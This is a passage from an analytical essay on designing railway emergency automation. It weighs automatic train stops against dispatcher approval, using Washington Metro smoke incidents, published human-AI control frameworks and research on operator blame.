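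All six designs begin timing at the alarm, but a fire starts earlier. WMSC (2023), the Washington Metro's safety regulator, describes a smoke incident at Van Ness station in February 2023. Smoke entered the station 14 seconds after an electrical flash in the tunnel, but the fire alarm came about two minutes after the flash. By then, a controller had cleared a second train into the station. A system that responded only to the fire alarm could not have kept that train out. One that also responded to the sudden loss of track power, a second after the flash, might have held the train at the red signal where its driver had called for instructions.

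### Approving and cancelling

When software has to wait for approval, even several minutes may not be enough if staff are unsure what the alarm means. WMSC (2023) describes an electrical fire in the tunnel between Woodley Park and Dupont Circle stations on 30 July 2022. The alarm reached the control centre at 9:07 p.m., and staff first tried to find out whether it was false. At 9:10 the controller told a train to hold at Woodley Park. The driver did not answer, possibly because the message never got through, and left for Dupont Circle.

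When the driver reported losing the signal that gives the train its permitted speed, the controller told the driver to continue and inspect the track. Metro's procedures forbade such inspections with passengers on board. At 9:13 the driver saw sparks coming from the tunnel wall. An automatic hold at 9:07 would have kept the train at the platform while people investigated.

Approval is still the better design for evacuating the terminal or reopening the station, where the earlier calculations favoured a human check.

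A veto window lets the dispatcher cancel an automatic stop before it takes effect. It protects the train even if the dispatcher is busy, but it has to end at the last moment when that train can still brake safely. If every window lasted 65 seconds, a train 60 seconds from the smoke would reach it before the brakes came on. That train would have to start braking within 35 seconds, which is too short for the camera check, so the dispatcher would have to guess or let the stop go ahead.

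A dispatcher can also cancel a response to a real fire. Twenty minutes after the Dupont Circle alarm, a supervisor on the platform saw no arcing and reported that the smoke was clearing, but the arcing in the tunnel lasted more than six hours. A camera picture of a clear platform is therefore weak grounds for a veto. The railway could also require a harmless explanation, such as a maintenance crew confirming that its work set off the detector.

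### Stopping or slowing first

In two of the designs, the software stops the train before anyone reviews the alarm. The broader design lets the software carry out the whole immediate response, which might include closing the station entrances, and people decide when to reverse it. In the narrower one, the software can stop trains, but only the dispatcher can change their routes.

One design lets software stop a train but requires a dispatcher to approve any new route. For example, a train might be stopped 1.9 km from the platform at an airport station, with a junction 600 metres before the station leading to a line that avoids it. The train has not yet reached the junction, so the dispatcher can finish the review and then send it around the station. Software that could also reroute trains could divert it immediately, but might send it towards a crowded platform. Waiting about a minute for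 a person to check the route is reasonable if the tunnel around the train is clear.

The best evidence for an automatic stop is an accident in which staff did not follow a rule to stop trains. NTSB's *L'Enfant Plaza Station Electrical Arcing and Smoke Accident* (2016) describes a Washington Metro train that ran into heavy smoke in a tunnel on 12 January 2015, with about 380 passengers on board. One passenger died and 91 people were injured. Metro's procedure was to stop all trains in both directions at the first report of smoke. The control centre instead followed its usual practice of asking the driver of a passenger train to look for the smoke. The NTSB concluded that following the procedure would have kept the accident train out of the smoke.

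Stricter instructions did not solve the problem. The NTSB recommended that Metro stop using passenger trains to investigate smoke, and a December 2019 directive barred track inspections by any train carrying passengers. Staff at WMSC (2020) wrote that sending passengers from a safe area through reported smoke "is not something that can be left to discretion". The Dupont Circle controller still sent a passenger train to inspect the track in 2022. Software that held trains short of reported smoke would not depend on a controller remembering the rule under pressure.

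An automated system would still depend on its sensors. The smoke detector nearest the L'Enfant Plaza fire went off 11 minutes before the train stopped in the tunnel, but a loose wire kept the alarm from reaching the control centre. A system that treated a lost connection as a possible fire could have held the trains. Track circuits already work this way, treating a broken wire as a train. The railway would have to repair faults quickly, as it would with the track-data check proposed after Fort Totten.

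Stopping a train can leave it in the smoke, as happened at Baku. At L'Enfant Plaza, the control centre also let the following train into the station, and the trapped train lost power before it could return. The software therefore has to hold the trains behind as well, so that the threatened train has room to go back. It also needs an exception for a train that is on fire or too close to stop before the smoke.

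Slowing a train has a similar weakness, because the train keeps approaching the danger while the dispatcher checks. In the example, the software should stop the train at 245 seconds if nobody has answered. Trains still at the previous station should wait there, as the second train at Daegu should have.

### Plans approved in advance

Engineers, dispatchers and the fire service can plan responses months before an emergency, leaving only the choice between them to be made during it. For the airport station, one plan might be to hold trains at the previous station and send passengers up through the terminal. Another might be to bring in an empty train to take people away from a fire in the terminal. A third could be to run the approaching train through the station without stopping.

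Advance planning is particularly useful for ventilation, because few dispatchers could work out the right fan settings in 5 seconds. Metro had no written procedure for using fans in a tunnel fire, and at L'Enfant Plaza the control centre turned on fans that drew smoke over the train and into the station. The NTSB recommended that Metro prepare fan settings for each location, based on engineering studies.

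A good plan can still fail if the alarm gives the wrong location. The Dupont Circle alarm came from a pumping station in the tunnel, but the controllers' screens labelled it a station alarm. Staff who worked from drawings found the right place, but others kept directing the response to the station. A detailed plan for a station fire could have sent the response to the wrong place even sooner. Holding every train heading for Dupont Circle would have worked with either location.

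The number of plans also affects how people choose. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Each person had up to 7 seconds to choose an action. The screen always showed six actions, but a simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the group. The correct action remained available in every situation except the last, in which every action led to a crash.

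In one experiment, people with only one available action decided faster and more accurately than those with two, four or six. Speed and accuracy did not differ significantly between two, four and six actions. If dispatchers behave similarly, cutting a menu from six plans to two may not help them, while cutting it to one may help but leaves them little to decide. The participants were not experts, and the AI was right in nine of the ten situations, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often people would reject a bad plan.

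### Three published frameworks

Several research groups have tried to set out general rules for sharing control between people and AI. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, cover railways, air traffic and power grids as part of the AI4REALNET project. They describe three arrangements:

- The AI gathers information and may suggest decisions, but a person carries them out.
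- The person and the AI can both decide and act, and keep each other informed.
- The AI carries out whole tasks by itself, and a person directs which tasks it performs.

The last arrangement must be able to fall back to a lower level of automation if something fails. That may work when a late train needs a new platform, but in the station example, a dispatcher who takes over after 50 seconds has 15 seconds to understand the situation and act. Experiments on takeovers give little reason to expect the dispatcher to succeed.

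Leyli-abadi and colleagues sensibly argue that no single division of work suits every situation, but they give no time limit for choosing one. They also include a regulatory officer who checks final decisions against agreed standards. For an emergency stop, the officer could check only the rule beforehand or the decision afterwards.

The paper applies the framework to GridOptions, a tool in an electricity control room that offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded power lines. The tool shows the advantages and disadvantages of each plan, and operators choose one and carry it out. This is similar to choosing among prepared plans, but GridOptions works up to 24 hours ahead. The paper reports no test on a railway or in an emergency. It suggests adding an alert whenever the software recommends an action for the first time, which would be useful both on railways and in emergencies.

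*Keeping an Eye on AI* puts more emphasis on who oversees the system, and divides oversight into three layers. People in the control room supervise individual decisions, engineers look for patterns over weeks or months and change the system, and compliance staff check that everyone follows the rules. For the airport station, the dispatcher would handle the alarm, engineers would investigate why the detector keeps giving false alarms, and an auditor would check that they had done so.

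In its air traffic example, controllers and their supervisors can override or ignore the AI's recommendations and disable a system that malfunctions. Logs record every action and conversation, and many organisations keep a basic backup system with just enough functions to land all aircraft safely. The example describes situations in which oversight is infeasible as "almost unheard of" in air traffic control. This is more plausible when software predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead than when a conflict develops in seconds.

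The researchers tested the framework by filling in a form for air traffic control and three other fields. In the hiring example, they found that two people with the same oversight duty might each leave it to the other. They did not measure whether using the form prevents accidents or improves decisions.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose "bounded autonomy". They add a fourth role to the usual three human roles, the human "in command", who sets goals and safety limits and decides when the software must hand over. They accept full automation where people are physically too slow, such as balancing an electricity grid within milliseconds, if the system has suitable safeguards. They say people should approve high-consequence decisions and take command in unexpected crises.

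These rules conflict in the station example. Sharma and Pursiainen require human approval or command for transport emergencies, yet a train may have to brake before anyone can approve it. Their table covers self-driving vehicles, drones and ships, so they may not have had railway control in mind. The conflict largely disappears if the railway applies the rules to each action separately. The software stops the train, a dispatcher approves any new route and the release, and managers set the limits beforehand. Sharma and Pursiainen base their scheme on earlier research and do not test it.

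Air traffic researchers have found a more demanding way to assess such systems. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, put AI agents through simulator exercises based on those that trainee controllers must pass. A regulator certifies the training course, and expert instructors help to judge the agents. A railway could test its software with its dispatcher exams in the same way. It would also have to test the dispatcher and software together, in exercises that include false alarms and telephone calls, because software that passes on its own may still be hard to supervise.

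### What people need in order to use their control

A right to intervene is of little use to a controller who is busy with other work. After the driver of the Dupont Circle train had moved to the other end to reverse away from the smoke, the train waited several minutes for permission while the controller answered staff who were not directly involved in the emergency. A second dispatcher adds little protection if both are busy answering the same calls, so one of them needs to be free of other duties.

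Staff also need the authority to refuse an instruction or leave a dangerous place. METRO Magazine's *D.C. train operator told to stay put in smoke-filled tunnel* (2015) reports that the driver trapped at L'Enfant Plaza repeatedly asked to return to the platform, but the control centre told him to stay put. Passengers were "yelling, screaming, kicking and banging on the glass doors". But letting drivers reverse without permission could cause a collision with the train behind. A safer arrangement would automatically keep the track behind a threatened train clear, so that the dispatcher could give permission immediately.

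Dispatchers need to practise working without the software to be able to take over when it fails. After L'Enfant Plaza, the NTSB recommended regular drills that included smoke alarms, and tests of whether control staff responded correctly. It did not specifically recommend switching off automation, but doing so follows from Bainbridge's argument that unused skills fade. A simulator could turn off automatic route setting halfway through a fire, when the dispatcher has the least time to remember how to manage without it. Drills should also include a wrong recommendation from the software, since dispatchers who cope well when it fails may still accept a bad plan from it.

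Logs should show whether a reviewer had a real chance to act. An entry with only the words "operator approved" does not distinguish a careful camera check from a click one second before the deadline. A useful log would include when the alarm appeared, which camera images the dispatcher opened and how much time remained. The recorder also needs its own power supply. At Van Ness, one train stopped recording some of its data a few minutes after the track lost power, because Metro had included the recorder in its battery-saving settings. The gap lasted about an hour and 20 minutes.

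Drivers need to know what automatic equipment has done. When the power went off at Van Ness, the driver of the first train stopped at the platform, opened and closed the doors as usual, and repeatedly tried to move off, without realising that the track had no power or noticing the heavy smoke behind the train. In the airport example, a cab message could read "Stopped automatically: smoke at the next station. Wait for the dispatcher." Passengers need a similar announcement, with an instruction to stay on board if the tunnel is dangerous.

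### Who takes the blame

A person who appears to be in control may take the blame for a decision they could not change. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Blaming the nearest operator protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But other people's decisions had left the operators with unreliable information. The control room had no direct indicator of an important water level, and a related reading misled them. Managers had also failed to deal with a recurring blockage.

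Certification can have a similar effect. Elish explains that an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even though people are bad at taking over suddenly. A railway could certify a 65-second veto window in the same way. If the dispatcher needed 70 seconds, the software would still have met its specification, and only the dispatcher would be recorded as having failed.

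Operators do not always take the blame. Elish gives the counterexample of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its technicians could not have known about the malfunction, and the public learned of the accidents only after months of inquiries had identified the manufacturer's fault. Elish examines public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. Elish shows how a reviewer can become a scapegoat, but not how often courts or employers treat one unfairly.

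Experiments on blame give mixed results. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people assigned more responsibility for a bad outcome to a person who worked with an AI than to one who worked with another person. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one study in which automated drivers received less blame than human ones when both made mistakes, and another in which they received more. Who gets more blame seems to depend on the situation, so a railway cannot use these studies to predict how the public would assign it.

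How responsible people feel may differ from how much others blame them. In the drone experiment, participants with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash than those with several. Participants in every group could reject all the actions, but they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. Faas and colleagues suggest that this was because rejecting them could not save the drone. A dispatcher who can only approve a stop or let the train continue into smoke also has little real choice if there is no time to check the alarm.

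### Whether to keep a reviewer who cannot act in time

The strongest practical reason to keep a person involved is that people receive information the software lacks. At Van Ness, the station manager and a driver both reported smoke at about the time the fire alarm went off. At L'Enfant Plaza, where the nearest detector's alarm never arrived, a report from someone on the scene could have prompted an earlier stop. A dispatcher can also recognise that one faulty detector has stopped four trains in an hour and disable it before it stops a fifth.

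People may cope better than software with emergencies that nobody planned for, though not reliably. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that software can behave unpredictably outside the conditions it was designed for, and that stress and too much information impair human judgement. Software or a person working alone could fail to handle a fire that also disables the signalling and crowds the next station. Human control also has a moral basis, because passengers may reasonably want an identifiable person to answer for decisions that put them in danger.

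These are good reasons to have a dispatcher who can start, correct and end an emergency response, but they do not show that the dispatcher must approve an urgent stop before it happens.

The opposing argument is that a reviewer without enough time falsely reassures everyone else. Suppose a railway's safety case assumes that the dispatcher catches half of the software's mistakes, but in practice no review finishes before the deadline. Twice as many mistakes then reach the trains as the railway expects. Removing the reviewer from the calculation would force the designers to improve the software or find another safeguard. Elish notes that Google changed the focus of its self-driving car programme after deciding that it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control to a driver in difficult situations.

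Faas and colleagues also ask whether the law should require human oversight when the person adds little to performance and has no meaningful choice. That question applies to approving a single stop, but it is a poor argument for leaving the control room empty, because someone still has to decide where the stopped train goes and when the station can reopen. If the software stops the train by itself, the managers who approved its rules should be responsible for that decision, and the railway should name them before an accident happens.

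The airport station is a borderline case, since the average review finishes only 5 seconds before the deadline. The railway could time dispatchers during realistic drills and rely on their review only if, say, 95 per cent finished in time. With an average of 60 seconds and a standard deviation of 10, the deadline would have to be about 76 seconds, which would use up nearly all of the braking margin. Shortening the review by about 11 seconds would be safer, and software that opened the right camera as soon as the alarm sounded might save that much.
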